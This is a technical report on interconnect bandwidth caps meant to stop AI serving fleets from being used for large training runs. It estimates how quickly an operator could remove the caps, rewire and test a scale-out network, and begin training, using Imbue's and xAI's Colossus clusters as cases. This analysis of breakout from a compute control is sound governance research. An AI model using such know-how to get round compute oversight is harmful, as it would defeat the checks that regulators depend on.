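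Lucid Computing relies on each rack's limited memory to make up the difference. The design is meant to stop the training of models about ten times larger than those the fleet may serve, which here means models with 60 trillion parameters. Even at only 8 bytes per parameter, training one takes 480 TB of memory, and a rack has 13.5 TB of fast GPU memory. A single copy of the model would have to span about 36 racks, which would send intermediate results through the capped links at every step. The racks also could not contact one another directly, because a router would assign each incoming request to a rack at random.

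Under these conditions, training would take at least 350 times as long, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. An AI research tool generated the analysis behind these figures, and Lucid Computing has yet to build the system. The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap of 10 Gb/s would reduce the minimum slowdown from 350 times to 35.

The design does not cover models that a single rack can train, which can be large. Training DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek's recipe takes about 8.1 TB of memory, and one rack has 13.5 TB. At the training speed Lucid Computing assumes, 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, one rack would complete V3's 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in about five months. A pod of 128 H100s, at the 400 trillion operations a second per GPU assumed earlier, would take a little over two years. The limit therefore becomes less effective as racks get faster, however slow the links between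 them, because each rack can do more training on its own.

### How long it takes to lift a limit

There seem to be no published times for undoing any of these limits, so the table gives estimates based on the work involved. It assumes a fleet of 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, grouped into about 780 pods of 128 GPUs. It also assumes the operator has openly left the government's agreement and has 20 people on site around the clock. They need five minutes for each switch, 15 minutes to remove a limiter and reconnect the link, and two minutes to plug in a cable. These times are guesses. A crew of 100 would finish in a fifth of the time.

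| Form of the limit | What the operator has to do | Places to visit | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software setting | Change the setting on all servers at once | None | Minutes |
| Physical switch for each pod | Move every switch to fast | 780 | 3 hours |
| Limiter in the cable path of each server | Remove it and reconnect the link | 12,500 | 6 to 7 days |
| Unplugged cable for each GPU | Plug every cable back in | 100,000 | 7 days |

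How quickly an operator can lift a limit enforced by a device in the cable path depends on who controls the device. AMD describes a setup in which its Salina DPU sits between the server and the network, draws only power from the server, and receives its instructions over the network. An operator with the right to give those instructions could lift the limit everywhere in minutes, as with a software setting. If only an outside body has that right, the operator has to remove the devices one by one.

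In a fleet built like Azure's, every GPU has its own 400 Gb/s port, so a pod of 128 GPUs has 128 links to the scale-out network. A single switch with a fast setting of 400 Gb/s can replace only one of them, so the operator would have to unplug the other 127 when the limit took effect, or put a limiter on each. If they were unplugged, changing the switch to its fast setting would restore 50 GB/s per pod, compared with the 131 GB/s that Llama's training needed. An ordinary training step would then take at least 16 seconds instead of six. The operator could still start training at once while a crew plugged in the other cables.

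The network also needs testing afterwards, because the links between capped pods have carried almost no traffic for months and may have unnoticed faults. This could add days to the first large run. A reasonable guess is that removing the cap, including testing, takes a few days if it is a software setting or a switch, and one to three weeks if it relies on limiters or unplugged cables. If the training run takes 90 days, even three weeks would lengthen breakout time by less than a quarter.

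The versions differ more in how much on-site work they require. Changing a software setting requires no one in the building, while plugging in 100,000 cables takes a week with a crew in every hall.

### Easy to fit, easy to abandon

These times are short because the limit is easy to install and change, which is also what makes it attractive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install simple software monitors and limiters with a couple of person-weeks of work and no new hardware. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments could easily adjust the size of the pods or the cap, and lift the limit altogether if large training runs became safe. Being able to lift it easily might also make governments more willing to sign.

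They cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after a change of president, to show how a government might use the same way out to abandon an agreement. They think a limit that has to last for decades needs something more permanent than networking equipment. They add that other mechanisms would also struggle against a state that openly defied the agreement for years, since it could build its own chips without restrictions. That is true, but building a new chip industry takes years, whereas a crew can move 780 switches in an afternoon.

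A permanent limit is also a problem, because the cap will need some adjustment for as long as chips and models keep changing. The thousandfold range of proposed caps shows this. A 1 Mb/s cap built into chips in 2024 would already be throttling text services on current racks.

Under an agreement, the operator could remove most of the cables between pods and keep one capped link for each pod. Inspectors could then raise or lower the cap as serving needs changed, but restoring the full scale-out network would take a week or more of manual work. It would take longer if the operator had to hand over the cables and switches and buy new ones.

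Lucid Computing's proposal would require more of operators than a bandwidth cap would. Each pod could only answer requests that arrive through the router. A model's web searches and programs would have to run outside the pod, so any company that offers AI agents would have to change its software. Random assignment would also send a user's next message to a pod that probably lacks the KV cache from the last one, so the pod would have to process the whole conversation again. This could add a lot of computation for a service like DeepSeek's, which reuses stored caches for over half of its input. But most of these burdens come from software and routing rules, and they would add little to the time an operator needs to leave the agreement.

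### Reinforcement learning

All of the caps are based on the assumption that training requires frequent averaging of very large gradients. Reinforcement learning fits this assumption poorly, because a serving fleet can, without conversion, generate the attempts that the model learns from. The more developers improve their models this way, the less inspectors can use conversion time to judge how much warning they have. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that interconnect limits may not be effective against reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small part of a model's parameters, but they tested neither.

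The developers of Composer 2 already work this way, sending updates of only a few gigabytes to the clusters that generate attempts. A 3 GB update would take 24 seconds at Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s, 50 minutes at 1 MB/s and almost seven hours at 125 KB/s. The lowest cap would leave the serving pods working with a model that was hours out of date, which would probably make the training less efficient but might not stop it.

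Lucid Computing replies that its design does not cover reinforcement learning within a single pod, but that the cap and the router still prevent an operator from spreading such training efficiently over many pods. This is convincing for parameter updates, which need heavy traffic between chips, but less convincing for generating attempts, which needs very little.

A second reply is that reinforcement learning needs an existing model to start from. A cap that blocks the initial training of larger models still restricts what developers can build, even if they can keep improving the models they have. How much it restricts them depends on how far reinforcement learning can improve those models. Scher and Thiergart similarly warned in 2024 that the limit would be much less effective if generating data came to account for most of the cost of training. Lucid Computing would address training inside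 a pod in a later phase, in which inspectors rerun some of the fleet's work to check that it matches what the operator declared.

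## Rewiring Imbue's 4,088-GPU cluster

A network may still not work after a crew has plugged every cable back in. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* (2024) describes a cluster of 511 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. The cluster had all its switches and cables, but because of a mistake in the wiring plan, the 320 InfiniBand switches formed eight separate networks instead of one. Imbue had to move cables at the top of the network to fix this. It then had to deal with overheating switches and links that kept failing before it could rely on the whole cluster for training.

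### How a fat tree connects thousands of GPUs

Imbue's network is a fat tree, the usual topology for large training clusters. The GPUs sit at the bottom, with tiers of switches above them. Data travels up until it reaches a switch that also leads to its destination, then back down. The tree is "fat" because its total capacity does not shrink toward the top, so all the GPUs can send data at full speed at once, wherever the data is going.

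This requirement determines how many switches and links the network needs. Suppose there are N GPUs, each with one network port, and every switch has k ports. Each bottom-tier switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for links to the middle tier, so the bottom tier needs N ÷ (k/2) = 2N/k switches. The middle tier receives N links from below and also uses half its ports in each direction, so it needs another 2N/k switches. The top tier has no tier above it, so its switches can use all k ports for the N links from the middle tier, and N/k switches are enough.

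| Tier | Switches | Links to the tier below | With N = 4,096 and k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | N/k | N | 64 switches, 4,096 links |
| Middle | 2N/k | N | 128 switches, 4,096 links |
| Bottom | 2N/k | N, to the GPUs | 128 switches, 4,096 links |
| Total | 5N/k | 3N | 320 switches, 12,288 links |

Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists these same numbers for a 4,096-GPU cluster, and the formula also matches its entries for 8,192 and 16,384 GPUs. Imbue reports 320 switches and "over 12,000 connections". Its cluster has 4,088 GPUs rather than 4,096 because the machines that manage the network need some of the ports.

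Smaller clusters can omit the middle tier and need only 3N/k switches and 2N links, but two tiers of 64-port switches can connect at most k²/2 = 2,048 GPUs. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, said in Latent Space's *State of the Art* (2024), a podcast interview, that the standard cluster at the time had 127 servers, or 1,016 GPUs, and two tiers. Imbue's cluster was four times that size and needed a third tier. Three tiers can connect up to k³/4 = 65,536 GPUs, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with about 300,000 links at three per GPU, would need bigger switches or a different design.

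### Eight networks instead of one

InfiniBand has a central manager, a program that finds every switch and works out the routes between them. When Imbue first started the manager, it could not detect any of the 320 switches, although the data center's staff confirmed that they had power and cables. Imbue's engineers then read the wiring list and found that the top tier did not connect the whole network, leaving eight groups of switches with no route between them.

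Imbue does not say how the eight networks divided up the GPUs, and there are two plausible ways. Each network may have served its own group of about 64 servers, in which case no training run could have used more than about 512 GPUs at full speed. Or each may have connected the GPUs in the same position in every server, so that one network linked all the first GPUs, another all the second ones, and so on. Engineers call such a set a rail. Separate rails would limit training much less, because a GPU can pass data over NVLink to a neighbor in the same server, which then sends it out on its own rail. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) mentions independent rails as one way to build a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. An interconnect limit that works by removing cables therefore has to separate groups of servers, because a fleet can still train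 if only its rails are separated.

Imbue does not say how many cables were moved or how long it took. If the mistake was confined to the top tier, the job involved at most that tier's 4,096 links. At the two minutes per cable assumed earlier, 20 people could move them all in seven hours. Ten minutes per cable may be more realistic, since a technician has to find the new port, reroute the cable and sometimes fetch a longer one. At that rate, the same crew would need about a day and a half. A data center that runs these links through patch panels could finish faster, because the technicians would have fewer places to visit.

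An operator can reduce the risk of wiring mistakes by checking the connections with software. Nvidia's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure* starts with a spreadsheet that lists each cable on its own line, with the rack, device and port at both ends. A script turns the spreadsheet into a map of the planned network, and the manager compares the map with the connections it finds. This comparison catches a cable in the wrong port, but it would probably not have caught Imbue's mistake, which was in the plan itself. Imbue added checks of this kind after the rewiring, to confirm that the connections matched the new design. Hasnie's *AI-Era Cloud Network Transformation* says automated checks save up to 90% of deployment time, but gives no source or example.

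### Hot ports and failing links

Once all the switches were visible to the manager, almost every port reported a high temperature, in some cases above 70°C, before any data had crossed the network. Hot air was flowing back to the front of the racks through open gaps between the switches. Imbue and the data center's staff found the cause quickly and worked around it.

The links themselves were harder to fix. Many ports had high error rates or kept switching between working and not working ("flapping"). A bad link often looked healthy until it had to carry data, so Imbue could not find the faults while the network was idle. Technicians cleaned and reseated the connectors that had raised alerts. Imbue disabled the transceivers that still caused trouble and waited for replacements.

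InfiniBand can route data around a broken link, but rerouting became unreliable when about 10% of the network had problems. Imbue kept training in the meantime, on 100 to 200 servers at a time. The engineers started a job on a random set of servers, saw how it performed and tried to keep the ones that worked. Changing the set also changed the links that the job used, so a new set could bring new faults.

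So few servers were usable because each one has eight links to the bottom tier and no spare for any of them. As a rough estimate, if one link in ten is bad and the bad links are randomly distributed, all eight links would be good on 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the servers, which is about 220 of the 511. If only one link in a hundred is bad, the share rises to 92%.

To find the remaining faults faster, Imbue wrote a program that pushed as much data as possible through every port at once. An ordinary training job would have tested the ports less thoroughly because the communication software keeps much of the traffic on NVLink inside each server. Most ports went above 97% of their theoretical capacity, and some switches temporarily crashed. Imbue accepted the ports that were still working at the end and disabled the rest or set them aside for repair. The test seems to have taken about a day.

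Some faults take longer to appear. Imbue ran a bandwidth test for about 15 minutes per server to catch network links that kept dropping and reconnecting. Another test, for random stalls in communication among several servers, could take 12 to 24 hours to reveal a problem, so Imbue usually ran it only on new or suspect servers. If a job on 48 servers kept failing, the engineers split them into six groups of eight and ran a small job on each group, then did the same with eight groups of six. If one job failed in each round, the server that had been in both failed jobs was probably faulty.

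Other faults showed up only as slow training. A run that started at less than a tenth of its expected speed usually had a hardware problem in the network, such as a dead switch. If a run reached only 60 to 80% of its expected speed, the most likely cause was a faulty link. One server with the wrong settings for direct transfers between its GPUs and network cards could slow the whole run to 30%.

### What a serving fleet would already have fixed

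Much of Imbue's work was on the servers rather than the network. About 10% of the servers failed to start because of broken power supplies, bad drives, loose wires or missing GPUs. Technicians had to reseat internal cables in about a quarter of them, and fixing a GPU could mean sliding a 200-pound server out of its rack. These were some of the first H100 servers Dell had built, and several problems needed new firmware from the manufacturer. The table is a judgment about which of the faults Imbue found would still occur in a working serving fleet.

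| Fault at Imbue | Would a serving fleet already have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| Servers that do not start, bad drives, missing GPUs | Yes |
| GPUs that fail under load | Mostly |
| Loose cables inside servers | Partly; those to unused network cards may still be loose |
| Voltage problems when GPUs, network cards, processors and drives all run at full load | Probably not |
| Wrong topology | No |
| Overheating switch ports | No |
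| Links that fail when they carry data | No |
| GPUs unable to use the network cards directly | No, unless the fleet served models over that network |

The voltage problems are easy to mistake for a server fault. Imbue saw them only when every part of the server was under heavy load at once, which usually happened only in a real training run. A server that has handled user requests for a year without trouble can still fail when training starts.

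An operator should expect faults like Imbue's in a network that has never carried training traffic. If the fleet once trained models and its operator later unplugged the cables under an agreement, most links have already passed their tests, although the connectors may have gathered dust since.

### How long the testing takes

Imbue gives no timetable beyond saying that it trained its model on its own infrastructure "in the span of a few months". When Latent Space's host asked what a reasonable timeline would be, Albrecht declined to say what was typical and talked about staffing instead. He said Imbue's infrastructure team had three to six people, with many more from Dell, Nvidia and the data center company H5. Albrecht thought a second cluster would go "a lot faster". Imbue says that in its first few months of using the cluster, its health checks were less thorough and jobs often failed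 without an obvious cause.

There seems to be no published time for recabling a cluster of this size, but a few companies have timed the work of getting a new one running. *Hyperscaler Cluster in 90 Days* (2025), from the cloud company Lambda, describes a cluster with thousands of GPUs and tens of thousands of cable ends to plug in. Lambda reports that testing and burn-in, which means running the equipment hard to expose weak parts, took less than ten of the 90 days. The company had bought equipment before the specifications were final, and it kept spares on site, so failed parts did not delay the work. This is marketing material, and Lambda probably would not have published it if the project had gone badly, so the timeline is best read as the pace of an experienced, well-prepared team.

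At the other extreme, the testing firm Principled Technologies timed the setup of a cluster with only two GPU servers and one InfiniBand switch. An in-house team needed about three hours to rack and cable the equipment, five and a half hours to validate it and six hours to fix what was wrong. Dell's own installers were much faster at every stage, but they still spent almost two hours on validation and repairs, compared with ten minutes on racking and cabling. These times are a poor guide to how long the same work would take with 4,000 GPUs. The ratio of validation and repair time to installation time may well rise with cluster size, because a large training job needs far more links to work at once.

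Experienced teams also do this kind of testing routinely. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, says that both training clusters needed a period of testing and burn-in, which uncovered badly seated cables. The operators of Aurora, a US supercomputer, test its network in stages. Before one successful benchmark run, they had 9,658 servers, 90% of the machine, exchange data at once, according to *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025).

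If the parts are on site, making the links reliable therefore probably takes longer than plugging them in. Twenty people could plug in all of Imbue's 12,288 links in less than a day at two minutes per cable, or in a little over four days at ten minutes per cable. Testing and repairs took Lambda up to ten days, and Imbue probably much longer. Extra workers help less with this than with cabling, because some faults appear only after a day of running, and a disabled link may have to wait for a new transceiver. For a fleet of about 4,000 GPUs with a miswired or untested network, a reasonable guess is one to two weeks for a team like Lambda's and one to two months for a first-time team.

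An operator could start training well before then. The 100 to 200 servers that Imbue used in the meantime had 800 to 1,600 GPUs. At the 400 trillion operations a second per GPU assumed earlier, 1,600 GPUs could do all the computing for DeepSeek-V3 in about 67 days, and 800 could do it in 134. Imbue's improvised jobs may not have run steadily enough for that, but an operator could still be ready to start a run of this size within days, even if converting the full cluster takes another month. More servers could join at a restart once their links passed the tests.

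### Networks that tolerate bad links

Newer equipment may shorten the search for faults. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, a paper by Nvidia engineers (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), calls the network perhaps the hardest part of a new cluster to get running quickly. Dust from the construction site gets into the optical connectors, and operators disable the affected links so that they do not slow down the rest. The paper describes an Ethernet network that spreads each stream of data over many paths, packet by packet. In a test on 60 servers, the engineers disabled enough links to imitate a cluster early in its life. With 10% fewer links, the slowest connections lost 11% of their bandwidth, roughly in proportion to the missing links. Conventional Ethernet lost disproportionately more. However, the disabled links stayed off throughout the test, while Imbue's kept dropping out and coming back.

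Araujo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, have dealt with flapping links in production by developing a protocol called MRC. The network card stops using a path as soon as it loses a packet there, and returns to the path only after repeated test packets get through. OpenAI started a training job on 75,000 GPUs without first telling the cards which links were bad, and within a couple of minutes losses had fallen below one packet per second per card. The operators now leave flapping links between switches in service and treat their repair as a low priority. They also no longer have to take a link down to repair it, and no longer worry much when a technician fixing one cable disturbs its neighbors.

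The networks that run MRC also have fewer parts to test. Each 800 Gb/s network card splits into several slower ports, which connect to separate parallel networks. If each card has eight 100 Gb/s ports, a switch with 64 ports at 800 Gb/s can instead have 512 at 100 Gb/s, and two tiers of switches are enough for 131,072 GPUs. By the formulas above, a two-tier network needs 3/5 as many switches and 2/3 as much optical equipment as a three-tier network with the same total bandwidth.

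The links between the servers and the bottom tier still need testing because they affect training. They make up half of all the links in a two-tier network, and Araujo and colleagues make sure that all of them work on every server before a large job starts. When one transceiver on a bottom-tier switch flapped during a job on 50,000 GPUs, the whole job slowed by about a quarter for a minute. If the transceiver on a network card flaps, the card loses all its ports at once and its connections fail.

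MRC also needs recent network cards. The companies have built it into Nvidia's ConnectX-8 and into cards from AMD and Broadcom, but Imbue's H100 servers have the older ConnectX-7. To use MRC, an operator with servers of that generation would have to replace eight cards in each server. Otherwise, the operator would have to find and fix the bad links much as Imbue did.

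## Installing the network of xAI's Colossus

Imbue had to correct and test a network that was already in place, but an operator whose fleet has no scale-out network has to install one. The fastest well-documented case at large scale is Colossus, which xAI built in an empty factory in Memphis in 2024. Nvidia (2024) reports that the facility and the machine took 122 days to build, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Training probably began on about a third of the 100,000 GPUs, and the rest took another nine weeks or so. Inspectors would therefore probably have more warning of a conversion on that scale than the 19-day figure suggests.

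### What the 19 days cover

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that xAI set up the entire 100,000-GPU machine in 19 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. The claim in Nvidia's written announcement is weaker, because it does not include the number of GPUs that were training on the nineteenth day. In a July 2024 interview quoted in The Stack's *Has Elon Musk's xAI broken a supercomputer deployment record?*, Elon Musk also gave 19 days as the time "from getting hardware to beginning training". Training began on 22 July, so the first rack must have arrived around 3 July.

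On 2 September 2024, Musk posted that xAI had brought the 100,000-GPU cluster online that weekend, 122 days after starting (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). That implies a start around 1 May, which is consistent with xAI's account. *Our gigafactory of compute* says xAI broke ground in May 2024 and completed a 200,000-GPU cluster 276 days later, in February 2025.

| Date | Day | Event |
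|---|---|---|
| About 1 May 2024 | 0 | Work on the site begins |
| About 3 July | 63 | First rack arrives |
| 22 July | 82 | Training begins, with power for about 32,000 GPUs |
| About 31 August | 122 | Musk's date for bringing 100,000 GPUs online |
| Late September | about 145 | All 100,000 GPUs run at once for the first time |
| February 2025 | 276 | Cluster reaches 200,000 GPUs |

The late September date comes from Semafor's *Elon Musk’s new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone*, which relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. If they are right, xAI took about 12 weeks to go from the first rack to a full cluster. However, a cluster can run every chip at once without training one model on all of them.

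xAI also says that it doubled the cluster in 92 days. Together with the first 122 days, this makes 214, which leaves 62 of the 276 days unexplained. Perhaps xAI started counting only when the second batch of hardware began to arrive. The company does not explain what the 92 days include, so they are weak evidence about installation time.

### Power, software and bad links

Electricity was the clearest obstacle in July. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'* (2024) reports estimates by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, based partly on satellite images. The site had about 8 MW from the grid and 35 MW from 14 mobile generators, enough for about 32,000 GPUs if xAI limited each GPU's power. All 100,000 GPUs needed about 155 MW. With another 50 MW from the grid, due in August at the earliest, the site could have run about 64,000 GPUs. In early September, two people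 who knew about xAI's chip order and the site's power supply thought that fewer than half of the chips were running, mainly because the site lacked power or networking equipment.

A serving fleet already has power for its GPUs, so a conversion would avoid most of this delay, but it might still run into the software trouble xAI had. At a 2026 company meeting, transcribed as *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), an engineer recalled that the training program stopped working properly at about 30,000 GPUs and that the team had to rewrite almost half of it. All the GPUs had to work in lockstep through steps of about five seconds, and the program had to keep making progress while links and switches dropped out and GPUs failed. Only about seven people were working on the training system at the time.

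The cluster's size makes such interruptions routine. Patel and Nishball (2024) assume in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that the link between a GPU and its first switch fails once every five years on average. With 100,000 such links, one fails about every 26 minutes. A company that has trained on 10,000 GPUs, where such a link fails about every four hours, may find that its software cannot handle ten times as many failures.

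xAI also had to deal with mismatched firmware and cable faults, according to Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*. The engineers unplugged cables to test the system's stability and rerouted some of them.

### What xAI had ready

The 19 days began after two months of work on the building, which was the shell of a former Electrolux factory. Buntz reports that xAI rented generators and a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States rather than wait for permanent equipment. Many of the GPUs were also available early. Hetzner says xAI took some from a supply that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, another of Musk's companies.

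The servers came as complete racks. Supermicro supplied about half of them and Dell the rest, according to an online technical summary by Lockwood. Supermicro now advertises that it runs racks under heavy load as a cluster, with the customer's software installed, before delivery, but it does not say how thoroughly it tested the racks for Colossus. It also advertises a capacity of 5,000 racks a month, while Colossus needed about 1,560 for its first 100,000 GPUs. By October 2024, Supermicro was shipping more than 100,000 GPUs a quarter in complete liquid-cooled racks, according to TechPowerUp's *Supermicro Currently Shipping Over 100,000 GPUs Per Quarter* (2024). Two large manufacturers could therefore deliver enough racks for a cluster the size of Colossus.

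An operator converting a serving fleet would start with some of these advantages and lack others:

| | xAI in July 2024 | Serving fleet with no scale-out network |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Enough for about a third of the GPUs | Enough for the GPUs, but perhaps not for added switches |
| Servers | New, with early faults still to find | Working |
| Network cards | Already in the servers | May be missing from all 12,500 servers |
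| Space for switches and cables | Halls designed for them | Whatever the existing layout leaves free |
| Users | None | May expect the service to stay online |

Installing missing network cards would add a lot of work. If a technician needs an hour to take a server out of service, fit eight cards and restart it, 12,500 servers would take 12,500 hours of work, or about six days for 200 technicians working ten hours a day. The one-hour figure is a guess, and the cards would not fit in servers without suitable slots.

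### Switches and links for 100,000 GPUs

Colossus uses Nvidia's SN5600 Ethernet switches, which can each provide 128 ports at 400 Gb/s. A full three-tier fat tree for 100,000 GPUs needs about 3,900 such switches and 300,000 links, according to the formulas used for Imbue's network.

An optical link needs a transceiver at each end, but one transceiver on the switch side can serve two 400 Gb/s ports. If every link were optical, the 100,000 GPU ends would need 100,000 transceivers and the 500,000 switch ends would need 250,000, for a total of about 350,000.

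Nvidia confirms that the Colossus network has three tiers, but neither it nor xAI seems to have published the number of switches. The rack layout gives a partial check on the formula's count. Kennedy (2024) toured the site for *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, which Supermicro sponsored, and found eight servers, or 64 GPUs, in each rack. The racks stand in groups of eight, and VentureBeat, in an article also sponsored by Supermicro, says each group has one networking rack. Each group therefore has 512 GPUs. A bottom-tier switch in a full fat tree serves 64 GPUs, so each networking rack would need eight such switches. About 195 groups would then have 1,560 bottom-tier switches, the same number the formula gives.

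The design of the upper tiers is less certain. Patel and Nishball say that nobody builds a full fat tree for clusters of this size, because the optical equipment costs too much. Companies instead build islands with full bandwidth inside them and less between them, which engineers call oversubscription. Meta used a ratio of 7:1 in a network for up to 32,000 GPUs, so its islands could exchange data at only a seventh of the speed inside them. Lockwood mentions a rumor that xAI did not design the four halls of Colossus to run as a single system. xAI describes Colossus as a single interconnected cluster, but such a cluster could still have lower bandwidth between the halls.

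An operator could use fewer switches and links by applying Meta's ratio to 128-port switches. Each middle-tier switch would use 112 ports for links down and 16 for links up. The network would have 14 islands of about 7,200 GPUs, and links to the top tier would fall from 100,000 to about 14,000. The whole network would need about 2,570 switches (roughly a third fewer) and about 214,000 links (29% fewer). Training can tolerate the reduction in top-tier links if each copy of the model fits inside an island.

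An operator could even leave out the top tier. Patel and Nishball report that one major company trains across several InfiniBand islands over its front-end Ethernet network. Each Colossus server has a 400 Gb/s front-end link, so a group of 128 GPUs in 16 servers has a combined 800 GB/s. Training Llama 3.1 405B required 131 GB/s for the gradients of 128 GPUs. If the front-end switches could carry that much traffic from every group at once, training would need no new links between islands. An interconnect limit therefore has to cap the front-end network as well as the scale-out network.

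Copper cables can replace many of the remaining optical links. In Nvidia's recommended layout, a server's eight GPUs connect to eight different switches, which may be up to 50 meters away. Patel and Nishball call this cabling extremely time-consuming. The alternative is to put a switch in the middle of each rack and connect it to all the rack's GPUs with short copper cables. In a cluster of 98,304 GPUs, this removes 98,304 transceivers from the server ends and makes a quarter to a third of the scale-out network copper. The rack's manufacturer can also test these links at the factory. xAI does not seem to have used this layout, since its switches are in separate racks. A serving fleet's racks are already installed, so the operator would have to fit the copper cables by hand, and could do so only in racks with room for a switch.

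### How long the cabling takes

There seems to be no published rate for installing links in a cluster this size, so this estimate again assumes ten minutes a link, with six to run the fiber through the trays and four to clean and plug in both ends. A full network of 300,000 links would then take 50,000 hours of work. A crew of 200, working ten hours a day, would finish in 25 days. At 20 minutes a link, the same crew would need 50 days.

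Bundles save time because a crew can lay many fibers at once. Kennedy saw that each fiber run at Colossus was labeled and the correct length, which also saves time searching and trimming. The times in the table are based on bundles of 16 links between switches, with half an hour to lay each bundle and still four minutes per link for work at its ends. Each copper cable inside a rack takes two minutes in this estimate.

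| Network for 100,000 GPUs | Links | Hours of work | Days for 200 technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fat tree, separate fibers | 300,000 | 50,000 | 25 |
| Full fat tree, bundles between switches | 300,000 | 36,000 | 18 |
| 7:1 oversubscription, separate fibers | 214,000 | 36,000 | 18 |
| 7:1 oversubscription, bundles, copper in the racks | 214,000 | 14,500 | 7 |

Bundles alone save only a week, because someone still has to clean and plug in every cable end. Combining them with copper and a smaller top tier saves much more time.

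The labor required does not rule out Huang's version of the 19 days. At ten minutes per link, about 260 technicians could have installed all 300,000 links in that time, and a site with 100,000 GPUs could have had that many people. Kennedy writes of a "surge of experts" at Colossus but gives no number. The power supply is a better reason for doubt, because it could run only about a third of the machine. For 32,000 GPUs, the same calculation gives 96,000 links and a crew of about 85.

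The crew must also mount, power and configure the switches. At an assumed four hours each, 3,900 switches take 15,600 hours of work, or eight days for the crew of 200. Installing the switches, cables and network cards takes about 78,000 hours, or 39 days, for the full design and about 37,000 hours, or 19 days, for the leanest design in the table. More people would shorten this until they began to get in each other's way, which would happen sooner in a hall full of running servers.

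### Space, power and cooling for the switches

The 3,900 switches would fill about 490 racks at eight per rack, the density inferred for the bottom tier of Colossus. That is nearly a third of the number of GPU racks, 1,560. An operator could pack the switches more densely if power and cooling allowed, and 7:1 oversubscription would reduce the total to about 320 racks. A hall designed only for serving may not have that much free floor space. If it doesn't, the operator could remove some GPU racks or put the upper tiers in a neighboring room and use longer fibers.

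Electricity for the network is easier to find. Patel and Nishball report that one of Nvidia's 64-port InfiniBand switches draws 747 watts with copper cables and up to 1,500 with optical transceivers, or about 23 watts a port. At that rate, the 500,000 switch ports of the full design would draw about 12 MW. The GPU servers draw about 1,275 watts per GPU, or 128 MW in all. If the site has no spare power, the operator could free 12 MW by switching off about 9,000 GPUs or running all of them slightly slower. New network cards would draw several more megawatts.

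Heat may be a bigger problem than total power because the switches concentrate it in a few racks. By the same figures, eight 128-port switches with optical links give off about 24 kW. Kennedy says that the optics in a modern switch can use much more power than the switch chip, and that a site like Colossus badly needs liquid-cooled switches. xAI cools its networking racks with rear-door heat exchangers, which pass the heat to the building's water pipes. A serving hall with liquid-cooled GPUs may have little spare air cooling, so its operator might have to install similar doors before turning on the new network.

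### Colossus II and slower builds

xAI has since built faster. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document that the company filed with US regulators in 2026 before selling shares to the public, gives times for both Colossus and its successor, Colossus II. The comparison below adds the other large builds.

| Build | Size | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first cluster | 100,000 H100s, 130 MW | 122 days |
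| Colossus, expansion | about 100,000 more GPUs | 92 days |
| Colossus II, first cluster | 110,000 GB200s, 210 MW | 91 days |
| Colossus II, second cluster | 110,000 GB300s, 220 MW | 64 days |
| Lambda's cluster | Thousands of GPUs | 90 days |
| Site for Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI | about 200 MW | 15 months |
| Industry benchmark for a new site | 100 MW | about 2 years |

These times do not all cover the same work. The 15 months come from *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), which compares how quickly companies get buildings ready and notes that GPUs start running some time later. It dates the start of Colossus II to 7 March 2025, when xAI bought a warehouse, and counts enough chillers for about 200 MW by 22 August, already 168 days later. SpaceX does not say when its 91 days began, but probably did not count from the purchase.

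Most of the difference between the fast and slow builds comes from construction and power, which converting a serving fleet would not require. The 64-day build is the closest match to a conversion, because SpaceX presents it as evidence of how fast it can expand an existing facility. But the 64 days presumably include moving in about 1,500 racks of GPUs, which a conversion would not require either, and the crews had recent practice from installing a similar cluster next door.

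GB200 and GB300 systems differ from the H100 servers at Colossus in that the factory assembles each rack's scale-up network, so technicians on site do not have to build it. Each GPU still needs its own link to the scale-out network if all are to communicate at full speed, and 110,000 GPUs would need about 330,000 links in a full three-tier design. But these GPUs do more computing than H100s, so the same training run needs fewer GPUs and fewer links.

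The number of parts explains much of the variation in installation time. The Stack notes that Cerebras, a maker of very large AI chips, had its Andromeda supercomputer running in three days in 2022. Andromeda has only 16 machines, so there was very little to connect.

### Converting one hall at a time

With parts on site, 200 technicians would need roughly three to six weeks to install a scale-out network for 100,000 GPUs. Testing would add at least a week or two, even if much of it overlapped with the cabling, and the first runs would probably expose problems in the training software. A reasonable guess is that an experienced team would need six to twelve weeks for the whole conversion. For comparison, Colossus took 12 weeks from its first rack to all GPUs running, and the second cluster at Colossus II took 64 days, or about nine weeks. A team that had never built such a network could take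 much longer.

The operator could start training before the whole network is installed. Colossus has four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each, and the same crew could install the switches, network cards and links of one hall in about ten days while the other three kept serving users. Training could begin in that hall after two weeks of testing.

Patel and Nishball estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations. At the 400 trillion operations per second per GPU assumed earlier, 25,000 H100s would perform that many in 25 days. The operator could have a model trained with that much computation about seven weeks after starting work, possibly before the last hall was ready.

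## Buying switches and optical links in 2026

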